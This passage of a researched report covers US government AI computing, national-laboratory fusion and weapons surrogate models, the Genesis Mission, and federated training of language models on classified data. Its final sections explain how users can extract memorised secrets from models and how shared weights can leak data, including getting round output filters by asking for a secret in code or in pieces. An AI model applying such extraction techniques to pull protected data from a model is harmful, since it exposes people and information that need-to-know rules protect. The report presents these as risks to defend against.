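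The 93 megawatts of the government's three largest machines are a sounder basis for comparison. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis had 946 megawatts in September 2026 and 1,246 by late November. The November figure is about 13 times the government machines' combined total. These estimates cover computing equipment but not cooling, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives an 80% chance that such an estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Even at the low end of that range, Colossus 2 would have more than nine times the power of the three machines.

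The gap partly reflects how the department buys computers. The Next Platform reported that the department had earlier asked suppliers for its next machines to fit within 20 to 60 megawatts. That limit was sensible for a laboratory that replaces one supercomputer every few years, but AI companies now build their own power plants.

### Money

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission. The money covers research grants, data and test facilities at many agencies, as well as computers. The Department of Defense's share is over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of Energy is offering $293 million in one call for research proposals, with $6 million to $15 million over three years for each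 of the larger projects.

Companies spend far more. Epoch AI's log shows that new equipment came into service at five American sites used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta between October 19 and November 5, 2026. The equipment added about $22.5 billion to the sites' estimated cost, more than four times the federal commitment to Genesis. The Abilene site has now cost an estimated $31.2 billion, about 50 times as much as El Capitan. The Pentagon's total request for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026 was less than half the estimated cost of Abilene.

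Companies also subsidise the state's work. In October Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). That is nearly half the government's own commitment. But companies set the price of their own credits, so the pledge may cost them less than its stated value. Credits also give a laboratory only temporary use of a company's machines and models, not ownership.

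The NNSA has also begun renting computing power for secret work. It is paying Amazon $10 million for a pilot in a classified cloud, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. Renting lets the agency start without waiting for a new machine, but makes it depend on Amazon for the hardware.

### Staff

With more money, state laboratories could catch up with companies in chips faster than in staff. The ordinary federal pay scale has a maximum of just under $200,000 a year, while a leading AI company can offer an experienced researcher several times that, plus shares. The contractors that run the national laboratories aren't bound by that scale, so Livermore can set pay more freely than a Pentagon office, but it still can't match company pay from a public budget.

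Secrecy further limits whom laboratories can hire, because a security clearance normally requires US citizenship. That rules out many of the foreign researchers whom American AI companies employ. The background check for a Top Secret clearance, or for the equivalent that covers nuclear weapons, often takes more than six months. Recruits can do unclassified research while they wait, so the delay matters most for projects that exist only on a classified network.

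The laboratories have people whom companies would like to hire. Their staff have spent decades making one program run across tens of thousands of chips, and their physicists can tell when a model's answer breaks a conservation law. Laboratory staff have much less experience training frontier language models, and companies share little of what they know about it.

That experience matters because the final training run is only part of the work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending much of their computing power on experiments to find the best training recipes. It also notes that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, although xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model. Some observers think this was because xAI lacked improvements its rivals had found. If a company with one of the world's largest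 clusters can fall short, a laboratory that borrowed enough chips for a single run would probably do worse.

### What a laboratory can train by itself

A national laboratory has ample computing power to adapt an existing model. A common rule is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Continued pretraining of an open-weight model with 70 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of technical reports would therefore take about 4.2 × 10^22 operations. One hundredth of El Capitan could do that in about 33 hours, running at 8-bit precision and 40% of peak speed. Fine-tuning takes even less computation. Many scientific models, which learn from simulations or measurements instead of general text, are also small enough for a laboratory to train from scratch.

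A laboratory could train a general language model from scratch if it accepted one a few years behind. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* roughly estimates that training Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model in early 2024, took 1.6 × 10^25 operations. All of El Capitan could perform that many in five or six days, and a tenth of it could do so in under two months. The laboratory would also need trillions of tokens of cleaned text and a team that knew how to use them. Since it can download better models for free, it would have little reason to train its own unless it had to know exactly what text the model had learned from.

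A laboratory that wants a frontier model has to get it from a company. Solstice might supply enough chips for a single training run, but a laboratory would also need chips for the many experiments that come first and researchers who know what to try. To use a company's model on a classified network, the laboratory must either persuade the company to install a copy of the weights there or rent access in a cloud approved for classified information.

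## Scientific models built in the national laboratories

The national laboratories have trained their own neural networks for years, mostly to predict what a physics simulation would produce. The Department of Energy now wants to build scientific models on a much larger scale through the Genesis Mission, but most of what it plans does not exist yet. The older work at the weapons laboratories gives a better idea of what these models can do.

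### Training a surrogate

A surrogate is a fast model that imitates a slow simulation. Lawrence Livermore has published several for its National Ignition Facility (NIF), where the world's largest laser compresses a millimetre-sized target of frozen fusion fuel. The aim is ignition, in which the fuel heats itself and releases more energy than the laser delivered. *Parallelizing Training of Deep Generative Models on Massive Scientific Datasets* (2019) lists uses for these surrogates, including planning better experiments and working out the physics behind a measurement.

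The designers first choose which inputs to vary, such as the size of the target or the timing of the laser pulse, and run the simulation for many combinations. Running every combination of ten values for each of nine inputs would take a billion runs, so they sample combinations from across the range. For *Meaningful uncertainties from deep neural network surrogates of large-scale numerical simulations* (2020), a Livermore team used 92,630 two-dimensional runs of HYDRA, a fusion simulation code, on one class of target. Each run produced both single numbers and images of the X-rays and neutrons that an experiment would give off.

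Next, the team trains a network to predict the outputs from the inputs. If f(x) is the simulation's result for inputs x, and g(x) is the network's prediction, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average of

(g(x) − f(x))²

over all the runs. The team then tests the network on runs that it kept out of the training data. This test measures how well the network copies the simulation, but it can't reveal errors in the simulation itself.

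An ordinary network also doesn't indicate how far off its answer might be, so the Livermore team trained its network to give a range with each prediction. Researchers can also check these ranges against held-out runs, where a 90% range should contain the simulation's result about nine times in ten.

Only experiments can expose the simulation's errors, but NIF runs far too few experiments to train a network from scratch. Livermore's physicists instead train a network on simulations, then retrain part of it on the experiments, a method called transfer learning. In *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion* (2021), the retrained network predicted several key measurements from recent NIF experiments with an error below 10%, far better than the simulations alone. The error could be much larger for a target very different from those in the data.

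A designer can then use the network to search for better designs. The network predicts the results of many designs, and the designer tests the most promising one and adds the result to the training data. *Transfer learning driven design optimization for inertial confinement fusion* (2022) tried this in a hypothetical series of experiments. The search came within 5% of the highest achievable neutron yield in fewer than 20 experiments. It covered a fairly small range of designs, so a real campaign might need more experiments.

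A surrogate's speed is easy to exaggerate if the comparison leaves out the simulations needed to train it. If a simulation takes an hour and the network takes a millisecond, the network is 3.6 million times faster, but the training simulations first took 92,630 hours of computing. The surrogate therefore saves computing time only if its users need many more than 92,630 predictions. Training the network can also be slow. The 2019 Livermore project trained on tens of millions of simpler simulations, and using 1,024 graphics processors instead of 16 made training about 70 times faster.

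Livermore's best-known prediction was a 74% chance of ignition in the NIF experiment of December 5, 2022, which became the first to achieve it. The prediction came from a model that combined simulations, neural networks and data from earlier experiments. It was a real test because the physicists made the forecast before the laser fired, but one success can't show that 74% was the right figure, since 60% or 90% would also have fitted the result. Brian Spears, who led that work, is now technical director of the Genesis Mission.

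### Certifying weapons without nuclear tests

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and none since. Its warheads have aged, and the laboratories have replaced some parts. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories must judge whether the warheads would still work and whether a new test is necessary. They rely on simulations, the records of old tests, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. NIF is part of this work because its targets briefly reach some of the conditions inside an exploding weapon.

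The laboratories express their confidence partly as a ratio, M/U. The margin, M, is the gap between the performance physicists expect from a stage of the weapon and the minimum that stage needs. U is the uncertainty in that gap. Suppose a stage must release at least 10 units of energy, and simulations predict 13 with an uncertainty of 2. The margin is 3, so the ratio is 1.5. If ageing lowers the prediction to 12, the ratio falls to 1, and the designers can no longer be confident that the weapon would work.

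To estimate U, physicists have to vary many uncertain quantities together, which can take thousands of simulations for each type of warhead. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, described to Vox's Joshua Keating how one can simulate a weapon with a chosen defect and then "blow it up 1000 different ways" (*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*). A surrogate greatly reduces the computing these studies need, but physicists have to add its own error to U.

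Predictions about warheads can't be checked as fully as predictions about fusion targets. Livermore can fire the laser again to see whether a prediction was right, but nobody can explode a 40-year-old warhead to check a prediction about ageing. This matters more if the laboratories use AI to change the weapons. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Vox that AI might help find an explosive that is less likely to go off by accident, or parts that are cheaper to make. The laboratory could test a new conventional explosive separately, but it couldn't test the whole weapon, and each change would take the design further from the designs in the old test records.

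Companies and weapons laboratories judge their models by different standards. A company can release a chatbot that is better on average than the last one and correct many of its faults after users complain. A weapons laboratory needs a particular prediction to be right, with an error estimate it can defend, and only a small number of cleared specialists will use the model. Los Alamos also has nuclear records that no company can buy, and it keeps some of the most sensitive ones off any network, on magnetic tapes that a robot fetches. Laboratories release models more slowly because new experiments or a change to the simulation can mean retraining and rechecking the surrogate before anyone relies on it.

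### OpenAI's model on Venado

The weapons laboratories also want general language models and have turned to companies for them. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at Livermore and Sandia share the machine. In May, OpenAI staff, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of the model o3 to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory later moved Venado to a classified network, which cut off some unclassified projects. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running there.

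The public terms are short. For work on nuclear security, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promises "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. It doesn't say who carries out the review or whether OpenAI can refuse a use. Neither announcement says whether the laboratory may retrain the model. Los Alamos has the weights on its own machine, so it doesn't need OpenAI to keep the model running, but it gets a newer model only when someone brings in new weights.

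Los Alamos named plutonium ageing as one of the planned uses but reported no results for it. Plutonium is radioactive, and each decay leaves a helium atom behind and knocks nearby atoms out of place, so the metal in a warhead's core changes over decades. A language model can help researchers search old reports, write analysis software and plan experiments, though it can't measure the changes itself.

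Staff at the laboratories took up the model quickly. Grider told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". That suggests the model saves them time, but it is little evidence of how often the model is wrong. Outsiders find that harder to judge when the questions are secret.

### The laboratories' own language models and agents

Argonne has made the most ambitious attempt among the laboratories to build its own language model, called AuroraGPT after the laboratory's Aurora supercomputer. In 2023 Argonne and Intel described plans for scientific models with as many as a trillion weights. The models Argonne has trained so far are much smaller. One has 7 billion weights and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 8 × 10^22 operations, about 1/200 of the estimate for Claude 3 Opus. A model of that size is most useful for studying how scientific text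 affects training.

Argonne's AERIS model shows that a laboratory can compete in weather forecasting. Its largest version has 80 billion weights and was trained on a public record of past weather rather than text. AERIS outperformed the main European ensemble forecast, which runs a physics simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions. Weather also suits this kind of model because its forecasts can be checked against new measurements every day.

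Los Alamos and Livermore have concentrated on agents that connect a language model to scientific software. Los Alamos's URSA divides a research problem among agents that plan the work, search the literature, and write and run code. The laboratory built the agents, but the underlying language model can come from a company. Livermore's Multi-Agent Design Assistant turns a designer's description of a fusion target into an input file for a simulation code, then starts the simulations on the laboratory's supercomputers. The results can train a surrogate model, which the agents use to choose further designs. Both laboratories have published examples of the agents completing a design task, but too few to establish how often the agents fail.

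### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is meant to make this kind of work routine. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and directs the Department of Energy to join its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories into one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers would use the platform to train scientific foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many problems in a field. They would also use it to run agents that propose and test hypotheses.

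The Department of Energy aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to its *Genesis Mission* page. There is no agreed measure of either, so it will be hard to tell whether the department has succeeded.

The platform has two main parts outside the weapons programme. The American Science Cloud connects the laboratories' computers and experimental facilities with commercial clouds. It is meant to give researchers catalogues of data and models, and a single system for controlling access to them. The Transformational AI Models Consortium writes reusable software for tasks such as preparing data and evaluating models. The NNSA pays for its own teams on the platform, and the Department of Energy leaves security-related research to a separate NNSA process.

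The order required a list of at least 20 scientific challenges, and the department chose 26. They include building particle accelerators that adjust themselves, designing materials for particular purposes, and making decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster. Another is to digitise eight decades of nuclear research in a secure, searchable database. That could be especially valuable to the weapons laboratories, whose old test records can't be replaced.

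The department had until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one challenge. It presented the platform a month early, at a meeting in Washington on July 22. After several delays, the audience watched a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of them, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The video showed a gateway where researchers can choose a company's model and start work without buying access themselves. The platform also has a single login for laboratories, universities and companies, which took months of technical and administrative work. These features should save researchers time, but they are not scientific results.

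The NNSA had announced a more concrete result in June. Aires Tide is an experimental flight test vehicle that the weapons laboratories designed with AI and supercomputers and built partly by 3D printing. In May they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah, and both tests succeeded. According to NNSA (2026), developing it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. The agency did not publish the costs behind the comparison or separate the effect of AI from that of 3D printing, which can save a lot of time on its own. The two supercomputers the laboratories used, Venado and El Capitan, were also already running before Genesis began.

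| Part of Genesis | Delivered by early December 2026 | Still promised |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | A first version, with a shared login and access to company models | Wider access for researchers and companies |
| Data | Hundreds of datasets prepared for AI | A large amount of older data, and upgraded instruments to collect more |
| Computers | Lux, alongside the older supercomputers | Solstice and Discovery |
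| Research | 297 projects selected | Results from most of them |
| Weapons work | Two flights of Aires Tide | The same speed and savings on later systems |

The research projects are still at an early stage. Most of the 278 teams chosen in July have first-phase awards of $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months. They must measure whether AI improves their research, and after about six months the Department of Energy decides whether they may compete for more funding. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One will fund a detailed computer model of a fusion device for the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and another will fund the design of microchips for space and other places with high radiation.

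### Delays, money and suppliers

Some of this work has come later than planned. The department expected to announce the larger awards by mid-September and did so on October 8, a minor delay. When Keating visited Los Alamos in January, the Mission and Vision supercomputers were due to start that summer. The NNSA's later dates, 2027 and 2028, are for full deployment, and parts of a machine can start work earlier. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the head of Genesis, says that "in a year, a lot got done", which is fair for the organisation of the programme.

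Money is a larger problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that an executive order can assign work to agencies but can't supply new funds or legal powers. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Congress hasn't yet agreed on a budget, so the laboratories are working at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11.

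"We are limited by funding," Gil said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. He wants larger appropriations and a law that would keep Genesis going under later presidents.

Critics also doubt that Genesis can make up for cuts to science elsewhere. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be part of a wider federal research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work. This is a strong objection because scientific models need new measurements, many of which come from work funded by ordinary research grants. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

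The laboratories depend on companies for chips as well as language models. Steve Monk, who manages high-performance computing at Sandia, called the outlook "a bit stressful" because chipmakers are designing for AI and supplies are short. In response, Sandia is testing chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up, according to Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*. Nvidia says it remains committed to scientific computing and wants chips that handle both that and AI.

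The department treats company involvement across Genesis as a way to do more than its own budget allows. "That's why partnerships are important", Gil told FedScoop. About 70 organisations have joined the Genesis consortium. Google has pledged $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). A project that builds its methods around a donated model will have to pay or switch models when such credits run out. Offering several companies' models through one gateway makes it easier to replace any one of them.

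## Training on classified data

Companies train language models mostly on public text, so even the best models have seen little of the material that weapons designers and intelligence analysts use. Commercial models "often fall short in their response to NNSA mission-relevant queries", Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia said in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. The three weapons laboratories have therefore begun to train a shared model on their own data. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* says the purpose is to shorten the modernisation of nuclear weapons, which takes over a decade, but does not estimate how much time a better model could save.

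An agency can have software look up the relevant classified documents each time someone asks a model a question, or it can train the model on the whole collection. This choice largely determines whether officials can still enforce the need-to-know rule.

### Looking documents up or training on them

The usual look-up method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software splits the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It turns the user's question into a list too, finds the passages with the most similar lists, and adds them to the question. The model uses these passages to answer, and its weights don't change.

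Document look-up preserves need-to-know restrictions because the software can search only the files that each user may see. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an Iraq analyst who asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system finds recent secret reports on naval deployments and passes them to the model. If she asks about agents in China, the system finds nothing in her library, and the model can't fill the gap because it never trained on such files. Look-up can still leak secrets if someone gives a document the wrong permissions, but an administrator can correct the permissions in minutes.

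Training spreads what the model learns across billions of weights, with no label to show which document a fact came from, so nobody can reliably switch off only the facts a given user isn't cleared to know. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," says Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst. Raymond's company prepares documents for look-up systems, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but his technical point is sound.

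| | Look-up | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Need to know | Software checks each document against the user's permissions | Any user may be able to reach anything the model learned |
| Adding a document | Takes effect once the software has indexed it | Waits for the next training run |
| Withdrawing a document | Delete it from the library | Retrain from a copy made before the model saw it |
| Background knowledge | Limited to the passages the software finds | Can draw on the whole collection |

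The last row shows why agencies still want to train models on classified data. A model that hasn't been trained on a laboratory's jargon may misinterpret the passages it receives, and answering some questions requires finding patterns across thousands of reports. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls the choice "kind of a Catch-22" because training a model on enough classified data to make it useful also puts too many secrets in it.

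The weapons laboratories have a further reason to train models on classified data: look-up needs access to the documents, and the laboratories can't easily share theirs with one another. Max Carlson, a Sandia researcher, describes the aim as sharing the model without sharing the data. This works only if the model can pass on general knowledge without revealing the particular facts that a laboratory has to protect from the model's users.

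### Federated averaging

The laboratories' answer is federated training, in which each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the weights. Sandia led the project, the NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme funded it, and a prototype was ready by December 2025. The team named it Chandler, after an Arizona city that symbolises a midpoint between the three laboratories. The laboratories' computing executives had to agree a memorandum of understanding on data management and transfers before the sites could exchange weights.

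Each round of training has four steps:

1. A server at Sandia sends the same weights to a small program at each laboratory.
2. The program submits a training job to the laboratory's supercomputer, which trains the model on local data.
3. The program returns the new weights through an encrypted connection that it opened itself, so the laboratory doesn't have to accept incoming connections.
4. The server averages the three sets of weights and starts the next round.

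NVIDIA's free NVFlare software coordinates the rounds, and Torchtitan, from Meta, does the training at each site. The averaging rule goes back to a 2017 paper by Brendan McMahan and colleagues:

w = Σ (n_k/n) w_k

Here w_k is the set of weights that site k returns, n_k is the amount of training data at that site, and n is the total across all sites. The server applies the formula separately to each of the model's billions of weights.

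Suppose sites A, B and C have 300, 150 and 50 million tokens, and one weight starts the round at 0.50. After local training, A returns 0.48, B returns 0.56 and C returns 0.70. The new weight is

0.6 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.526.

An unweighted average would give 0.58. Site C's data moved its own copy of the model by 0.20 but moves the shared model by only 0.02, because C has a tenth of the tokens. Weighting by tokens can dilute much of what a small site with unusual knowledge contributes.

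If each site took a single step of ordinary gradient descent per round, this average would equal the result of training on the pooled data. Site k would return w₀ − ηg_k, where w₀ is the starting weight, η the step size and g_k the slope of the error on the site's data. The weighted average would be w₀ minus η times the slope of the error on all the data. In practice, each site takes many steps per round because exchanging weights is slow. The sites' weights diverge between exchanges, so the average only approximates pooled training.

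### The training runs

*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026), a set of slides from mid-2026, gives the fullest account of the runs. The team started from Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, and later added NVIDIA's 30-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Nano. All the runs below were continued pretraining.

For testing, the team used about 2 billion tokens of scientific papers posted on the public archive arXiv since January 2024. Llama 3's training data ended in December 2023, so it had not been trained on these papers. Because the papers were public, the team could also train a model on all of them at one site and compare it with the federated version. The laboratories can't make that comparison with data that can't be moved. Equations, figures, references and macros in the papers caused problems.

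The laboratories have much less data of their own. Sandia's first dataset had about 150 million tokens, while leading commercial models train on tens of trillions, over 100,000 times as many.

The table gives the training times for two passes through the papers. The federated runs split the papers equally among the laboratories and exchanged weights eight times.

| Model | Chips | All the papers at one site | Sandia's third alone | Federated |
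|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 4 AMD MI300A | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion weights | 4 Nvidia H100 | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion weights | 64 AMD MI300A | 38 hours | 12 hours | Unfinished |

Since the three laboratories work at the same time, a federated run with no delays would take about as long as Sandia's third alone. The actual runs took 4 hours longer for the smallest model and 13 hours longer for the middle one. Some of the extra time may have been spent waiting for a supercomputer, which Carlson doesn't separate from the time spent exchanging weights.

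Memory was the first serious obstacle. Carlson says one copy of the 70-billion-weight model takes about 130 GB in 32-bit numbers, and Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026) repeat the figure in *From Pilots to Production*. However, that size fits 16-bit numbers. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights need 140 GB, or about 130 in the binary gigabytes that computers often report. At 32 bits, they need 280 GB. A server holding three returned copies and their average would need 560 GB at 16 bits, and twice that at 32.

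The coordinating programs run on login nodes, the shared computers through which researchers reach a supercomputer, and these have little spare memory. That ruled out swarm learning for the larger models, because swarm learning does the averaging on the login node of a randomly chosen laboratory. The developers of the federated software compressed the weights for transfer and streamed them from files, which avoids loading whole models into memory. Carlson no longer considers memory a bottleneck.

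Reliability problems were harder to fix. Jobs on the AMD chips often timed out, and Torchtitan was changing so fast that the team struggled to keep a working version. A fault at one laboratory can hold up all three, so the software has to save the state of the whole run to restart it.

Synchronisation wastes time even when nothing breaks. The server and the laboratories' programs are busy for only a small part of a run but must stay in contact throughout, and a round ends only when the slowest site has finished. In a separate Department of Energy project, researchers found that waiting in supercomputer queues could take up most of the total time. They designed a method that accounts for the expected wait, and in simulations with real queue records it reached a target accuracy 60% faster than existing methods.

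### What the laboratories have shown

When Carlson presented the slides, the team was still working on the federated run with 70 billion weights, fine-tuning, and a technique for training on very long documents. Carlson reports that reinforcement learning with another language model as the judge improved the model but required far more resources. The slides include no scores for this improvement or any other measure of quality.

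In September 2026 Kotevska and colleagues reported that the laboratories had moved the system to larger classified machines, including El Capitan, and used it to train models on their own data. The paper describes the data as "proprietary", though an appendix refers to a "classified portion" of the work. Training speed for the 8-billion-weight model rose almost in proportion to the number of machines, up to 32, on both AMD and Nvidia chips. The paper has no quality scores for the three-laboratory model either. The public evidence therefore shows that the laboratories can train a joint model, but not whether it answers questions about nuclear weapons any better than the Llama model they started from.

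Results elsewhere suggest that the method is sound. The project that studied queues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama model on chemistry tasks at four of the department's open-science supercomputers, each holding a different part of the data. Over eight rounds the error on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37, meaning the typical probability the model gave to the right token rose from about 25% to 69%. The shared model also beat every model that a single site trained alone. *Photon*, a system for federated pretraining from scratch, produced models of up to 7 billion weights that predicted text better than models trained in the ordinary centralised way. Neither result shows how well the method works at 70 billion weights.

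Companies also use federated training to learn from data that they won't hand over. In a trial with 10 million artificial transactions, the payments network Swift and 13 banks trained a shared model that was twice as effective at detecting known fraud as a single bank's model, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases*. The shared model only flags suspicious payments, though, while a language model can answer almost any question a user types.

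### The Pentagon's plan for company models

The Department of Defense is considering a more centralised approach. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the department planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that commercial language models had until then only read such data when answering questions. Training would store information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models' weights.

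Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* names OpenAI and xAI as the likely suppliers. The companies would train a copy of a model in data centres approved for classified projects. The Defense Department would keep ownership of the data, though company employees with the right clearance could see them in rare cases. Before using any classified data, the department wanted to test the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

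These accounts leave open who would own the trained weights, which may matter more than who owns the data. A company that owned the weights might want them back at the end of a contract, even though they would contain traces of the classified data. If the department owned them, it would still need the company's software and probably its engineers to retrain them.

The military copy would be separate, so members of the public couldn't ask it questions. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, sees the risk inside the department, where a shared model could give staff information above their clearance.

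The department has since brought more commercial AI onto its classified networks. Setty (2026), in *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*, reported agreements with Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others on May 1. In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos announced an AI cloud inside secure data centres for intelligence and defence agencies, according to Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. Such a cloud could host the planned training. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other suppliers', but this involved using finished models rather than training them.

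*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. The papers, many of them heavily redacted, show that companies built military prototypes that became the basis of tools on classified networks. As of early December, no official or company appears to have confirmed that training on classified data has begun.

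### What users can extract from a model

Mehta's concern is based on a well-documented weakness. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. They do so more often if the passage appeared many times in the training data, if the model is large, or if the user supplies more of the surrounding text.

A model's output can match its training data without being a leak. The model might guess that Jane Doe's email address is jane.doe@ followed by her employer's name without having seen the address, or it might copy something the user typed. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should run the same test on similar text from outside the training data and see how often the model reproduces it.

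In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how many times a private detail must appear in training data before a model reproduces it. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. After training, they gave the model the text that preceded each detail and checked whether its answer contained the detail. They also kept 1,000 similar details out of training for comparison.

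The study tested three kinds of training on four small models. The first was ordinary fine-tuning. The second used clipping, which limits how far any single example can change the weights. The third added random noise to the clipped changes, which gives a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The table shows the lowest repetition count tested at which a model reproduced at least half of the details.

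| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 times | 50 times | Never |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 times | 20 times | Never |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 times | 50 times | Never |
| VaultGemma 1B | Never | Never | Never |

With noise added during fine-tuning, no model leaked any details, even after 50 repetitions. VaultGemma also resisted extraction under ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because Google had used differential privacy in its pretraining.

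Ten repetitions isn't many for an intelligence archive, where the same agent or weapon part may appear in hundreds of reports. The laboratories' models are also up to 70 times larger than the Llama model in this test, and larger models tend to memorise more. But the attacker in the test knew the exact words before each secret, and the fine-tuning had taught the models to pick out private details. An outsider would rarely have such help, though a cleared employee who knows how another office writes its reports might come closer to guessing the wording.

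The test counted only exact matches. A model that described an agent's job, city and habits without giving a name would have passed, even though those details might be enough to identify the agent. Noor and colleagues also found that common statistical measures of memorisation don't reliably identify which details a model will reveal, so a security office can't rely on deleting the secrets that such a measure flags.

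Federated training adds another way for data to leak, because sites send each other model weights. When a model trains on one sentence, the weight changes in some layers are multiples of the numbers that represent the sentence, so someone who sees the changes may be able to work out the text. Training on millions of tokens between exchanges makes the text much harder to recover, but doesn't guarantee that none of it can be.

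A participant can also subtract its own share from the average. In the example above, site A knows that it contributed 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288 of the new weight, 0.526, so B and C together contributed 0.238. With only two sites, A could work out the other's weights exactly. Kotevska and colleagues acknowledge that shared weights carry a residual risk of leakage, which the laboratories manage through reviews and other controls, and say that nobody has yet validated a way to measure this leakage on systems of this size.

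### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is a separate model for each compartment, open only to people who may see all of its training data. But people hold different combinations of permissions, and ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations. Although an agency would need models only for the combinations its staff hold, each full copy of a 70-billion-weight model takes 140 GB and needs its own training and testing. An agency could save space by keeping one common model and training a small add-on for each compartment, typically less than a gigabyte. However, add-ons trained separately may not work well together, and none of them would learn connections between compartments.

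Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the result. Take two collections, D and D′, that differ by one record. For any set S of possible trained models, the guarantee is

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. Since e⁵ is about 148, the guarantee allows a single record to make some outcomes about 148 times more likely, which is weak protection in theory. The guarantee weakens further if a secret is repeated. For a secret that appears in 50 records, the exponent grows to 250, and the limit is too high to offer any meaningful protection. The perfect score in the experiment is therefore encouraging evidence about the attacks they tried, but the mathematical guarantee is too weak to show that better attacks would also fail.

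The noise also makes models worse at their tasks, by an amount that varied among the four models. Differential privacy poses a more basic problem for intelligence work because it limits how much a model depends on any one document, and an analyst may need a fact that appears in only one report.

An agency can filter names, places or whole documents out of the data before training. Deleting duplicates also helps, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text, but it misses secrets that are repeated in different words. The more thoroughly the agency filters, the less its model learns beyond what a public model contains. Filters on the model's answers catch some leaks after training, though a user can try to get round them by asking for a secret in code or in pieces.

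Encryption can protect the weights as they travel between laboratories. Secure aggregation lets the server average the laboratories' contributions without seeing any individual one. Neither measure stops a user from questioning the finished model or helps if a rival steals its weights.

An agency could also train a model on material that all the intended users may read, such as manuals, glossaries and old technical reports, and have it look up compartmented files in a library that checks each user's permissions. The model would learn the jargon without learning secrets such as agents' names. It would still miss patterns that appear only when someone reads across compartments, but the need-to-know rule keeps most human analysts from seeing those as well.

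## Adapting commercial models for military users

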